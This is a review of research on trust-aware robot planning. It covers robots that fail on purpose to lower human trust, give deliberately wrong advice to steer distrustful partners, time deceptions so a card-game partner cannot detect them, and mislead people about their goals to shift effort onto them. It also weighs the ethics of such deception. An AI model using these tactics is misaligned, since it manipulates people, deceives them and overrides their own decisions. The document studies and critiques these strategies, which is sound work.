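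A robot that plans up to a fixed end point also relies on the supervisor not anticipating its change in behaviour near the end. In these models, the supervisor reacts to what the robot has done and never considers its reasons. A supervisor who knew that the robot had little left to gain from their trust might sensibly watch the last few jobs more closely. The robot would then be stopped more often than it had planned for, and would save less by changing its behaviour.

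Sheng and colleagues' trust-based route has the same weakness at its end. It reaches the pedestrian only in the last segment, when the driver has seen the car handle easier incidents and is less likely to take over. Drivers' trust was falling as they arrived, but this did not count against the route because the rewards stopped at K. That is reasonable for a single trip, but a commuter will begin tomorrow's trip with whatever trust is left from today's.

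When the planner is rewarded for trust on arrival, it instead chooses a route where the last encounter is with an oncoming truck. Sheng and colleagues justify this objective because trust at the end of a trip may affect whether people use automated cars in future. The objective is a rough substitute for planning several trips at once, since it rewards high trust whether or not the car will benefit from it or deserves it. A planner that covered a whole week of commuting could keep the original rewards. It would protect the driver's trust from Monday to Thursday because later trips depend on it, then leave the pedestrian until last again on Friday evening, when no trips remain.

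## When does the robot lower trust on purpose?

In simulations, a robot using the trust-POMDP lowers the person's trust when it is likely to break the wine glass and the person is likely to let it try. It does this by deliberately failing with objects it could have handled. The robot never failed in the experiments, but for simulations in the longer article, Chen and colleagues made it bad at handling the glass, so the team did better if the person stepped in.

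### A robot that will probably break the glass

The changed robot fails at the glass 90% of the time. If the person stays put, the average result at the glass is:

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8

An intervention still earns 0, so every ten percentage points on the chance that the person stays put cost the team 0.78 points.

Chen and colleagues first computed a policy for a robot that cannot fail on purpose. This robot reaches for the glass first. Trust is fairly low at the start and rises with each success, so the person is most likely to step in at the first object.

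In the earlier example with three bottles and the glass, taking the bottles first raised from 35% to 60% the chance that a low-trust person would let the robot take the glass. A capable robot benefits from this increase, but a robot that breaks nine glasses in ten would lose about 1.9 points because of it.

If the myopic robot knew that it would probably break the glass, it would instead leave the glass until last, because discounting makes a later loss count for slightly less.

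### Failing at the bottles

Chen and colleagues then gave the robot the option of failing on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The glass still broke 90% of the time. The new policy starts with the can, and its next moves depend on the person's response:

- If the person stays put, the robot infers that trust is high. It fails at the bottles on purpose to bring trust down, and reaches for the glass last, when the person is more likely to stop it.
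- If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low. It skips the failures and reaches for the glass at the third step.

(One sentence in the published article has these the wrong way round, with the robot failing at the bottles after an intervention. That contradicts the article's own description of the policy and its sample runs, and it would make little sense, so it is probably a slip.)

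Moving the can reveals more about the person's trust than moving a bottle would. Moving the glass would reveal even more, but the robot gauges trust before it risks the glass.

### Why failing can pay

A deliberately dropped bottle carries no penalty, so the robot gives up only the 0.3 points for a success, or at most 0.9 points for all three bottles. An attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so failing with all three bottles raises the robot's expected total reward if it lowers the chance that the person stays put at the glass by more than 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. If a bottle were still worth 1 point, the failures would have to lower that chance by about 38 percentage points. This is presumably why Chen and colleagues reduced the reward, although they do not give a reason.

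These thresholds are somewhat high, because the robot would not collect the full reward for the bottles anyway. If the decision formula also uses the new reward of 0.3, a person lets the robot take a bottle only 50% to 57% of the time. The three bottles are then worth about half a point on average, so a cut of six or seven percentage points is enough. But failing also becomes less effective, because a person who takes the bottle away never sees the robot drop it. Three attempts to fail would produce fewer than two failures on average.

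We can use the earlier made-up numbers, with two levels of trust, to see when the plan works. Suppose also that a failure has a 20% chance of moving trust from high to low. The table gives the average points from the three bottles and the glass, without discounting.

| Plan | If trust is high | If trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottles | −6.18 | −2.26 |
| Bottles, then glass | −6.18 | −3.91 |
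| Fail at the bottles, then glass | −5.50 | −2.76 |

With a trusting person, failing at the bottles lowers the chance that they stay put at the glass from 86% to 71%. This raises the robot's score at the glass by 1.19 points and lowers it at the bottles by 0.51. A distrustful person in this example has no trust left to lose, so failing would lose half a point for no benefit, and the robot should take the glass first. If each bottle were worth 1 point, failing would be a mistake even with a trusting person, because it would lower the average score from −4.56 to −5.24.

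The robot should deliberately fail at the bottles if it thinks high trust is more than about 42% likely. Suppose it starts with that probability at 50% and reaches for the can. If the person intervenes, the probability falls to 31%, and the robot should go for the glass. If the person doesn't intervene, the probability rises to 59%, then to 72% once the person has seen the robot succeed with the can. The robot should then fail at the bottles.

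The test has a drawback, because a success with the can raises trust just when the robot needs it to be low. In this example the drawback slightly outweighs the benefit, and the robot would do about 0.08 points better by leaving the can until last. In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to people, the benefit apparently outweighed the drawback, since the computed policy includes the test.

### A robot that only wants to be trusted

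Chen and colleagues compared this policy with one that maximizes trust and ignores points. The trust-maximizing robot also takes the glass first. They explain in the preprint that the person is most likely to intervene at the start, and a person who intervenes doesn't see the robot fail. An early failure also damages trust less, because trust has further to fall once it has risen.

In the published article, the trust-POMDP robot averaged −1.33 points and the trust-maximizing robot −1.67, over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy (F(1,19998) = 29.42, p < 0.001). The preprint gives −1.36 and −1.65. Both robots lose points on average because even the better policy often fails to prevent the attempt at the glass. The trust-POMDP robot loses no points on other objects, so its average of −1.33 means the simulated person stays put at the glass in at least 17% of runs.

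The comparison also shows roughly how much the deliberate failures help. A robot whose goal is to be trusted has no reason to fail on purpose, so its policy is close to taking the glass first and then doing everything else properly. Using the can to test the person's trust, then failing at the bottles if the person seems trusting, scores about a third of a point higher.

The gain is small. Chen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.1, and their F value implies one nearer 0.08. An experiment with people would need about 2,700 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect.

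As in the earlier simulation, the p-value is very low only because there were so many runs. With 1,000 runs of each policy, the same difference would have given an F of about 2.9, which is not significant at the usual threshold.

The test also couldn't have shown that the model was wrong about people, because the simulated people again follow the model that the robot used to plan. A significant result confirms only that the planner worked. If dropping a bottle doesn't lower real people's trust, no number of simulation runs will reveal it. Chen and colleagues did not test either policy on participants.

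They describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust, which is accurate for the glass. But the robot can handle bottles well, and a person who has watched it drop three of them will think that it can't. The failures make the person's opinion more accurate about the glass by making it less accurate about the bottles. The model has a single level of trust for all objects, so it cannot represent the new error. The error does no harm within the task because the bottles are gone by then, but if the same person cleared a table with the robot the next day, they would have reason to intervene when it reached for a bottle.

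### Would people react as the model predicts?

Failing on purpose to lower trust works only if the failure changes what the person does next, not just how they rate the robot. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where it apparently didn't. The 26 participants first saw a robot guide people in an ordinary setting, then had to decide whether to follow it when alarms went off and artificial smoke filled the building. All 26 followed it, although half had seen it guide badly minutes earlier.

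This is a reason not to assume that a visible failure will make people cautious. It is weaker evidence against the robot's plan at the table, which needs only a modest change in behaviour. If seeing the failure had made 12% of people refuse to follow, there would still have been about a 19% chance that all 13 people who saw it followed. People in a smoke-filled building may also want guidance more than someone watching an arm reach for a glass wants help.

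How long the effect lasts also matters. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. Some videos showed one of five kinds of failure, sometimes followed by a success. After each video, participants bet money on the robot or on a coin toss. Successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, and a success straight after a failure had the same effect as one with no failure before it.

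To get a person to intervene at the glass, a robot should therefore fail immediately beforehand. The policy of Chen and colleagues does this by handling the can first, then failing at the bottles just before the glass. The result also suggests that a robot that lowers trust too far could regain it by succeeding at its task.

The model assumes that the person mistakes a deliberate failure for a genuine one. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023) studied a robot that openly turns against its partner. Participants played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, and stood to lose a chocolate if they guessed wrong. The robot first built trust, then described its own limitations, then violated trust by being mean or playing against its teammate, and finally apologized and behaved well again.

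Trust fell significantly after the violation compared with the first stage (p = 0.005) and rose again after the apology (p = 0.01). Moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003), but trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly (p = 0.07). Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in performance trust. All participants also went through the stages in the same order. Even so, the pattern is a problem for a robot that fails on purpose. A person who realizes the failure is deliberate may conclude that the robot is uncooperative, which the trust-POMDP cannot represent, and still think it is able to lift a glass.

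Geiskkovitch and Young (2020), in *Children's Overtrust*, propose deliberate errors for a different purpose, to stop young children from trusting robots too much. They suggest making the errors outside the robot's main job, to protect the trust it needs there. For example, a robot tutor could answer maths questions promptly but hesitate over questions on other subjects. They call the approach "somewhat controversial" and report no experiment of their own on it. They also point out that errors do not always lower children's trust, and suggest that the robot could draw attention to an error by adding that it doesn't always know everything. A robot could often say this without making an error first.

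The table-clearing idea comes closest to being tested in Zhang and Soh's experiment with kitchen utensils, where the robot scored better by lowering trust. This supports the claim that lower trust can help a team of real people and robots, but Zhang and Soh did not compare lowering trust with a plain warning.

### Telling the person instead

Chen and colleagues used failures partly because their robot arm could not speak. They also doubt that speech would be enough. They note that Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore the warning after the autopilot has performed well for thousands of miles. The argument is fair for a car that someone drives every day, but less convincing for a five-object task with a robot the person has just met.

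An experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) suggests that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes, either relying on the drone's automatic inspection or looking at the pictures themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a storm began. An on-screen indicator showed the inspection's reliability throughout.

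The group that had only the indicator inspected 15% of the checkpoints themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a significant change. For the other groups, the program also gave a warning when someone kept choosing the automatic inspection in the storm. The most effective warning was a written message, "This choice might not be a good idea." People who received it did 63% of inspections themselves in the storm, compared with 37% to 42% for those who received a warning sign, a falling tone or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes.

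So a constant display did little, in line with the doubts of Chen and colleagues, but a message at the moment of the decision cut reliance on the automatic inspection from 78% to 37%. That 41-percentage-point drop is more than three times the 12 points that would justify sacrificing the bottles, and showing the message requires no sacrifice. However, the two tasks are too different for the figure to carry over directly, and the message appeared repeatedly, whereas the table has only one glass. The people who saw the message became better at telling potholes from clear road, but the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The analysis covers only the 116 of 194 participants who inspected enough checkpoints. Most of the others had flown the drone off course.

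In a study of automated driving, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) had a vehicle warn drivers who trusted it too much and encourage those who trusted it too little. Trust moved in the intended direction in both cases, and drivers spent about 40% less time with miscalibrated trust.

Asking for help may lower people's reliance on a robot when it is likely to be wrong, while raising their trust overall. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), people worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. Both could display "I Need Assistance", but one was much better at detecting when it was likely to be wrong. In the first round, participants let through an average of 2.37 errors out of 50 images with this classifier, compared with 4.75 with the other. They also made fewer unnecessary takeovers and reported about 34% more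 trust.

Warmsley and colleagues tested only 16 people, all engineers and scientists from their own laboratory, and compared good requests for help with poor ones rather than with no requests at all. But the result shows why a single level of trust is too coarse, since it doesn't distinguish between items. A robot that asks for help at the right moment tells people which item to be careful about, whereas failing on purpose makes them more careful about everything.

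A robot arm that can't speak can do something similar by moving. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) presented a way for a robot to show what it is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy, for example, the robot keeps its grip on the cup and raises its elbow, imitating the lift its hand can't make. In a user study, these movements helped people better understand the task and the obstacle, and made them more willing to work with the robot again.

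Kwon and colleagues argue that simply failing is often uninformative, because the robot may stop before anyone can tell what it was attempting. Their method covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck, so it would not work unchanged for a glass that slips. A robot could still reach towards the glass and stop short, giving the person time to take it.

The trust-POMDP robot has to clear the whole table, so it must eventually try to pick up a glass that it expects to break unless somebody stops it. If it could leave the glass for the person, the team would earn 0 for it, the same as for an intervention. The robot could then put away the bottles and the can properly, and since none of those can lose points, the team's average would be above zero instead of −1.33. Deliberate failure is the best plan in these simulations partly because Chen and colleagues gave the robot no way to decline a job.

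## When does planning with trust become manipulation?

A robot that drops bottles on purpose does so to make the person guard the glass. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that instead lowers trust because it can steer a distrustful person by giving them bad advice. They call this behaviour "manipulative", although the robot and the person are working towards the same score.

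### A person who does the opposite

In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot enters each site first, scans it and advises the person whether to wear protective gear. The gear is heavy and slows the search, but a person who meets a threat without it gets hurt. With the researchers' weights for lost health and lost time, each site has one of these costs:

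| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Person wears the gear | 61 | 50 |
| Person goes without | 110 | 6 |

The team's score is minus the total cost. At these costs, the person should wear the gear if the chance of a threat is above 47%.

Trust follows Guo and Yang's earlier model, with its running totals of good and bad experiences. The two totals set the shape of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Advice that turns out to be right adds 10 to the good total, and advice that turns out to be wrong adds 20 to the bad total. Average trust is the good total divided by the sum of the two. Someone who starts with 50 good and 100 bad has an average trust of 0.33, which rises to 0.38 after one success or falls to 0.29 after one failure. (The article's text swaps the names of the totals, but its update rule works this way.)

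Guo and colleagues compare two models of how a person responds to a robot's advice. In both, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their average trust. In the disuse model, the person otherwise ignores the robot and relies on an intelligence report from before the mission. In the reverse-psychology model, the person otherwise does the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose average trust is 0.33 and the robot is sure that a site contains a threat. If it advises a reverse-psychology person to wear the gear, they will probably leave it off, and the average penalty is 93.7. If it advises them not to, they will probably put it on, and the average penalty is 77.3. So the robot does better by giving bad advice. The person then finds the threat, sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes them more likely to do the opposite next time. At a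 trust of 0, the robot would control the person as completely as at a trust of 1. At 0.5, its advice makes no difference.

The robot can also lower trust further than it can raise it. Even an accurate robot knows only the probability of a threat, so its honest advice is right about 75% of the time. Because failures count double, trust in an honest robot would settle at about 0.60 in the long run. A robot that always gave the opposite advice would be right about 25% of the time, and trust in it would settle at about 0.14. Reverse-psychology people would do the opposite of its advice 86% of the time, but would follow the honest robot only 60% of the time. In the computed policy, the robot starts giving bad advice even when trust is slightly above 0.5.

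With disuse people, bad advice has no such benefit. Someone who ignores the robot makes the same choice whatever it advises, so honest advice is the best policy. Guo and colleagues did find one case in which a disuse person's distrust is useful. If the robot's planner assumes that the intelligence report is more accurate than the robot's own scan, the team does better when the person ignores the robot. Lower trust is useful for a similar reason before the clumsy robot at the table reaches for the glass.

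### A reward for gaining trust

To prevent the bad advice, Guo and colleagues add a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its advice turns out to be right. At site number k, the bonus is:

80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

This gives 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. The early bonuses outweigh the 16 points that bad advice saves in the example above. At the last site, the robot still gives bad advice to anyone who distrusts it. Guo and colleagues call this a trust-seeking reward, but it rewards accurate advice, which seems safer than rewarding trust itself.

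They simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of settings. These are the average results for an accurate robot when trust starts at 0.33:

| What the robot assumes about people | Reward | Score with reverse-psychology people | Score with disuse people | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Trust-seeking | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
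| Disuse | Task only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Trust-seeking | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

When the robot correctly assumes reverse psychology, the bonus raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowers the score by 65 points. That loss leaves the team only slightly better off than someone who tossed a coin at every site, who would average about −851. The bonus keeps the robot from driving trust down, but 15 sites are too few to build much trust, and the person's trust stays close to the level where advice has little effect. Even the manipulative robot's score of −768 is worse than the roughly −735 that a person would average by ignoring the robot and using the intelligence report.

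When the robot correctly assumes disuse, the bonus changes almost nothing, because the robot was already giving honest advice. The bonus also lowers the score only slightly when trust starts at 0.67. With reverse-psychology people, the score falls from −798 to −801 in that case, and final trust rises from 0.60 to 0.63.

A wrong assumption about how people respond when they distrust the robot does more damage than the bonus. If the robot expects people to do the opposite of what it advises (reverse psychology) but they ignore the advice, its bad advice lowers the score from −711 to −809. If it expects them to ignore its advice (disuse) but they do the opposite, it gives honest advice that they mostly reverse, and the score is −878, which is worse than tossing a coin. Both errors matter much less when trust starts high, since people then usually follow the advice.

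The bonus makes the first error less harmful, raising the score from −809 to −763. But a designer who didn't know how people would react, and cared only about the score, would never choose the bonus, because whatever the mix of the two types, the robot would score higher on average either by assuming disuse or by assuming reverse psychology without the bonus. Assuming disuse scores higher than the manipulative policy if fewer than about 47% of people do the opposite, and it leaves trust higher than any alternative.

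Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but they tested neither model on participants. The manipulation in their simulation depends on people reliably doing the opposite of what the robot advises. If few real people do that, the best remedy is a more accurate model of how people decide, which would remove the robot's reason to give bad advice.

### Bad advice in a card game

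*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) is a later attempt to curb reverse psychology, also in simulation. The name stands for "trust-aware robot policy with theory of mind", where theory of mind is the ability to reason about what someone else believes. The setting is the card game Cheat. An opponent puts cards face down and announces what they are, and the robot's partner decides whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent cheated, but the partner doesn't know that the robot knows. The robot can only advise the partner whether to make the accusation.

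The simulated partner is designed to do the opposite. In one typical situation, a partner with a trust of 0.3 accuses 45% of the time if the robot recommends it and 55% if the robot advises against it. The partner's trust changes only after an accusation, because that is when the cards are turned over.

Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice, then used reinforcement learning to train three policies on the recordings. The "team performance" policy earns a reward only for the cards. The "global trust" policy also earns a reward for trust at every step, while the ToP-ToM policy earns the trust reward only when trust is below half. (One sentence in the article reverses this condition, but the formula is clear.) The last two columns count how often the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner.

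| Policy | Partner's accuracy, low trust | Partner's accuracy, high trust | Reverse psychology when the opponent cheated | Reverse psychology when the opponent was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team performance | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Global trust | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

Compared with the team-performance policy, ToP-ToM uses reverse psychology 58% less often overall, but more than three times as often when the opponent is honest. This is because the partner can discover the trick only when the opponent cheated. In that case, the trick leads to an accusation, the cards are turned over, and the partner sees that the advice was bad. When the opponent was honest, the trick prevents an accusation, so the cards stay face down and the partner never learns that the robot gave false advice.

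Yu and colleagues consider this the best way to use reverse psychology, since it helps the team without damaging trust. But it is hard to recommend as a remedy for manipulation, because the partner can't detect about 88% of the remaining deceptions.

The policy also makes a distrustful partner less accurate than random advice does (42% against 53%), and its overall accuracy of 63% is barely above the 61% for random advice. The formula for the trust reward may partly explain this. The reward equals the partner's trust while trust is below half and drops to zero above that, so a trust of 0.49 earns the robot almost as much as five cards, while a trust of 0.51 earns nothing extra. This rewards the robot for keeping its partner slightly distrustful, which can't be what the researchers wanted.

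### A robot with its own goal

In the search mission and the card game, the robot has the same goal as its partner. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots whose goals differ from the person's. They also define trust differently. In their model, a trusting person assumes that the robot simply does what is best for its own goal and isn't acting to influence anyone.

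Their basic example is a game with two players and two steps. A person and a robot are setting a table, and at each step either can bring up to two plates, though not both at once. Each plate on the table at the end is worth 1 point to both players. Carrying plates takes effort, which costs the robot 0.2 times the square of the number it carries and the person 0.25 times the square. The person doesn't know how much effort costs the robot. What the robot should do depends on which of four models of the person it uses:

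| The robot treats the person as someone who… | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| already knows its goal (conservative) | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| will believe anything about its goal (optimistic) | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| knows it may be trying to influence them (rational) | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| assumes it isn't trying to influence them (trusting) | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

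A robot that finds carrying easy should bring two plates at a time. When it brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the next two. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

In this table, the rational person avoids the trick only because they start out fairly confident that carrying is easy for the robot. If they have no idea how easy it is, a single plate persuades them too, and the results are the same as for the trusting person. So suspicion alone is not much protection for someone who knows little about the robot.

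Misleading a person can also leave them better off. In another simulation, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal. A robot that treats the person as trusting first pulls the table the wrong way, so the person concludes that the robot doesn't care much about reaching the goal and pushes harder. Both then have lower costs than with the conservative or optimistic robot. But when the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pulling sometimes just wasted effort.

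Losey and Sadigh tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other followed a simple rule based on the trusting model and unbalanced the pole at the start of each trial to get the person more involved. Each participant did five trials with each version, and half used the unhelpful version first.

With the robot that unbalanced the pole, participants were in control more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pole was upright less of the time (p < 0.05). Both versions of the robot had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but participants' agreement that this was the goal averaged 3.45 on a seven-point scale for this version, compared with 5.60 for the helpful one. They felt they understood the two versions about equally well (5.05 and 5.45), so they didn't notice that the robot had misled them. The survey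 tests seem to treat each person's two answers as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence, but the difference in beliefs is large.

Losey and Sadigh suggest that this kind of behaviour could help in rehabilitation, where patients may make less effort if a robot assists them too much. A patient might well want a robot that pushes them to do more, but might object if it does so by giving the false impression that their success isn't one of its goals.

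### Is a shared goal enough?

The trust-POMDP leaves out integrity and benevolence partly because the person and the robot share a goal. Some ethicists use a similar argument to decide when deception is wrong. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) reports Sorell and Draper's view that robotic deception is wrong only when the deceiver wants the person to do something that serves the deceiver's interests. By this standard, the plate-carrying robot does wrong, but the robot on the search mission doesn't.

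Deceiving people for their own good sometimes seems reasonable. *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018) discusses whether it could be acceptable for a robot assistant to do this, and gives the example of a rescue robot that calms someone who is panicking so that they are more likely to survive. The same defence would cover a robot that gets someone to wear protective gear by advising them not to.

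Sharkey and Sharkey reject this standard. They argue that a robot can deceive someone without anybody intending it, and that we should judge deception by its likely effects on people and society, regardless of intent. Their main concern is robots that seem to have feelings, but the argument applies here too. After 15 sites with the manipulative robot, average trust has fallen to 0.22, even though the robot's scans are accurate. Guo and colleagues warn that people may eventually stop using such a robot. The planner doesn't count that loss, because its mission ends at the last site. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that the long-term consequences of robot deception deserve more attention in general.

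Even when the robot and the person share a goal, somebody has to choose the weights, and the person may also disagree with those. In the search mission, the researchers' weights imply that a person should leave the gear off when the chance of a threat is 40%, but many people would rather wear it. They can act on their own view of the risk if the robot gives them an honest estimate, but not if it tricks them into leaving the gear off. This is close to the Kantian objection that deception is wrong even when it helps, because it fails to respect the person as someone who makes their own decisions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions both deception and a lack of "respect for humanity" among the things that can make a robot objectionable.

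Even so, a shared goal prevents some of the worst behaviour. The robot that breaks nine glasses in ten gets a better reward when the person steps in only because its reward counts the breakage. If the reward left out that penalty, perhaps because the manufacturer doesn't pay for glasses, an attempt would be worth 0.3 points to the robot. It would then have a reason to build trust so that people let it break more glasses. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* makes the related recommendation to ask whose motives a robot's signals really serve, since its goals can often be traced back to its designers.

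### Does the robot intend to manipulate?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A robot that uses a trust-POMDP has an incentive to change what people think of it, because trust affects its score.

Whether a machine acts with intent depends on the definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal under which a system intends a behaviour if it reasons or plans about how that behaviour affects its objective. This separates deliberate influence from accidental influence. The trust-POMDP fits the definition almost exactly, since it compares actions by predicting how each would change trust and how that change would affect the score. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other ways to attribute intention to a machine, such as by what its designers wanted or what effects they could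 have foreseen. The deliberate failures are intentional by any of these tests, because the planner chose them for their effect on trust.

But the robot also has an incentive and an intention to change trust when it takes the bottles first, so we can't use these features to tell which plan is manipulative, and the remaining criteria are covertness and harm.

### Disclosure

One test for covertness is whether the plan would still work if the person knew the reason for it. Taking the bottles first would probably pass, because the robot's successes would still be real even if people knew from a sign that it starts with easy objects so that they can see how it performs. Reverse psychology would fail, because a person who knew that the advice was the opposite of the robot's aim could reverse it again. The robot that unbalances the pole would also fail once people knew that its goal was an upright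 pole.

This test isn't enough on its own. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points out that some manipulation is open, such as a guilt trip. A robot that told people it felt hurt whenever they intervened would put unfair pressure on them without hiding what it wanted.

Disclosing deception can also reduce people's trust in a robot when it is being honest. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) reports an experiment with the displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people outside. Participants who had been told that the display might deceive them trusted it significantly less than those who hadn't, whether or not it did. A general notice that a robot may sometimes fail on purpose could therefore make people doubt its real successes as well. But the finding is also an argument against the deception itself, since people may lose trust in honest robots once they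 know that some robots deceive.

Specific information avoids this difficulty. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes verbal, visual, audible and physical cues a robot can use to reduce a person's trust when they overestimate the robot. The message in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment was such a cue, and it worked without misleading anyone. Researchers don't always separate these cues from deception in discussing calibration. Jelínek and Fischer, for example, tested transparency and deliberate trust violation as two strategies for the same purpose.

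A robot can also plan to influence people without planning to change their trust. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) models an automated car that signals to a human driver when both reach an intersection at about the same time. A driver with full trust treats the signal as evidence and updates their beliefs, while less trusting drivers update less. The model treats trust as known and fixed, so the car can't gain anything by changing it and can influence the driver only through the signal.

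### Consent

Some forms of deception would be more acceptable if the person agreed to them beforehand, even without knowing when they would happen, much as patients in a drug trial may agree to take either the drug or a placebo. For example, a rehabilitation patient might agree to let a robot sometimes work against them without announcing it each time. The patient would know the general method and could refuse it.

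*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) is about the difficulty of informed consent with social robots, and planning with trust makes consent harder. Someone who agrees to let a robot "calibrate" their trust may expect it to correct their mistakes, and not realize that it could leave them with a false belief about bottles to give them a more accurate one about a glass.

Consent also covers only the people who were asked. A guest who helps to clear the table may never have seen the user agreement. The problem is greater on the road, because drivers have no say in which cars they meet. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that trades off influence over other drivers against their trust.

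The loyalty people can expect from a robot may depend on its role. Danaher distinguishes "thin" relationships, such as a market exchange, from "thick" ones, such as friendship. He argues that companion and care robots can be in thick relationships with their users, and that in that case they owe them special loyalty. Deceiving a user against their interests would then be a betrayal. He puts automated vehicles in the thin category, where contracts and user agreements set most of the duties. The arm that clears the table probably belongs there too, though it might not if it worked in the home of someone who depended on it for daily care.

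### Bottles first

The case for calling this calibration is strong when the robot is as capable as it was in the experiments. The person sees real successes, becomes justifiably more confident in the robot, and forms no false beliefs that harm them. They can also still stop the arm at any time.

The objection to planning with trust is that the robot chooses which evidence the person sees first. Someone who watches it move a bottle successfully learns little about how it will handle a glass. Danaher mentions "paltering", which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, and a series of easy successes can have a similar effect.

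Whether it does depends on how good the robot is with the glass. Suppose the robot never drops a bottle but breaks the glass 30% of the time. An attempt at the glass loses 0.6 points on average, so the person ought to step in. Seeing the robot handle three bottles successfully would make them less likely to do so, even though the robot had shown them nothing false. A planner with the correct failure rate and a penalty for breaking the glass would have an incentive not to build this trust. One with the wrong failure rate might build it anyway, so the designers need to measure the robot's reliability with each kind of object before they let it plan around trust.

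### Failing on purpose

Danaher defines robotic deception as a robot's use of a signal in a way that violates people's normal expectations of that signal and serves some further purpose. A deliberate drop fits this definition. People expect a dropped bottle to mean that the robot couldn't hold it, and the robot drops it to change what they do about the glass. The drop is an example of what Danaher calls hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals an ability it has. He considers this the most worrying kind of robotic deception.

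He also accepts that it can be justified if it serves a greater good, at least where no special loyalty is owed. The table-clearing robot has a reasonable claim to that justification because it shares the person's goal, a sealed bottle does no damage when it falls, and the person becomes more cautious about a glass that is likely to break.

But if the robot can stop short of the glass, it can give the same warning without misleading anyone about the bottles. A good outcome therefore isn't enough to justify deliberate failure. The failure would have to be the only way to prevent a serious harm, as it might be if the robot couldn't stop, signal or hand over the task. Even then, a designer who can foresee that situation well enough to program the failure could usually fit a warning light instead.

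## How has the model been extended to other tasks and hidden states?

In the table-clearing model, trust is the only hidden state, points are the only goal, and the robot chooses only which object to take next. Later planners relax each of these limits. Some keep trust as the hidden state, while others replace it with something more specific, such as what the person wants or whether they expect the robot to give way.

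### Hidden goals and abilities

The trust-POMDP can mistake a disagreement about the goal for low trust in the robot's ability. The model in *Getting to Know One Another*, by Joshua Lee, Harold Soh and two colleagues in Singapore, separates them. They call it the TICC-POMDP, for "Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration", but despite the name its state contains no level of trust. It has three other hidden parts:

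- the person's goal, which they know but can't tell the robot
- how well the person can perform each action
- how well the person thinks the robot can perform each action

The model defines ability as the chance that an action succeeds, and estimates it by counting successes and failures. For example, someone who starts with an imaginary count of one success and one failure gives the robot a 50% chance of succeeding. After watching three successes, they raise that to 80%. Each action has its own count, so the model can represent a person who trusts the robot with cups but not with sweets.

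The robot also earns a reward for calibration. At each step, the planner measures the overlap between the person's estimate of the robot's success rate and the true rate. If the person thinks the robot succeeds half the time and it actually succeeds 80% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus 0.2 for failure, or 0.7. A perfect match gives 1. Unlike the table-clearing robot, this robot therefore has a reason to correct a person's opinion even when doing so earns no extra points on the task.

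The model includes "teaching actions" that always fail, to show people what the robot can't do. Joshua Lee and colleagues point out that a real robot doesn't have to drop anything and could show its limits with a gesture instead. In their experiment, the robot hovered above an item it couldn't pick up.

### Planning one decision at a time

SARSOP, the solver for the table-clearing task, computes the whole policy before the robot starts, which is practical with that task's 224 states. The largest version of the shopping task that Joshua Lee and colleagues simulated had over ten billion possible combinations of collected items. The hidden goals and abilities multiply that number, and the counts of successes and failures can keep growing as long as the partners work together.

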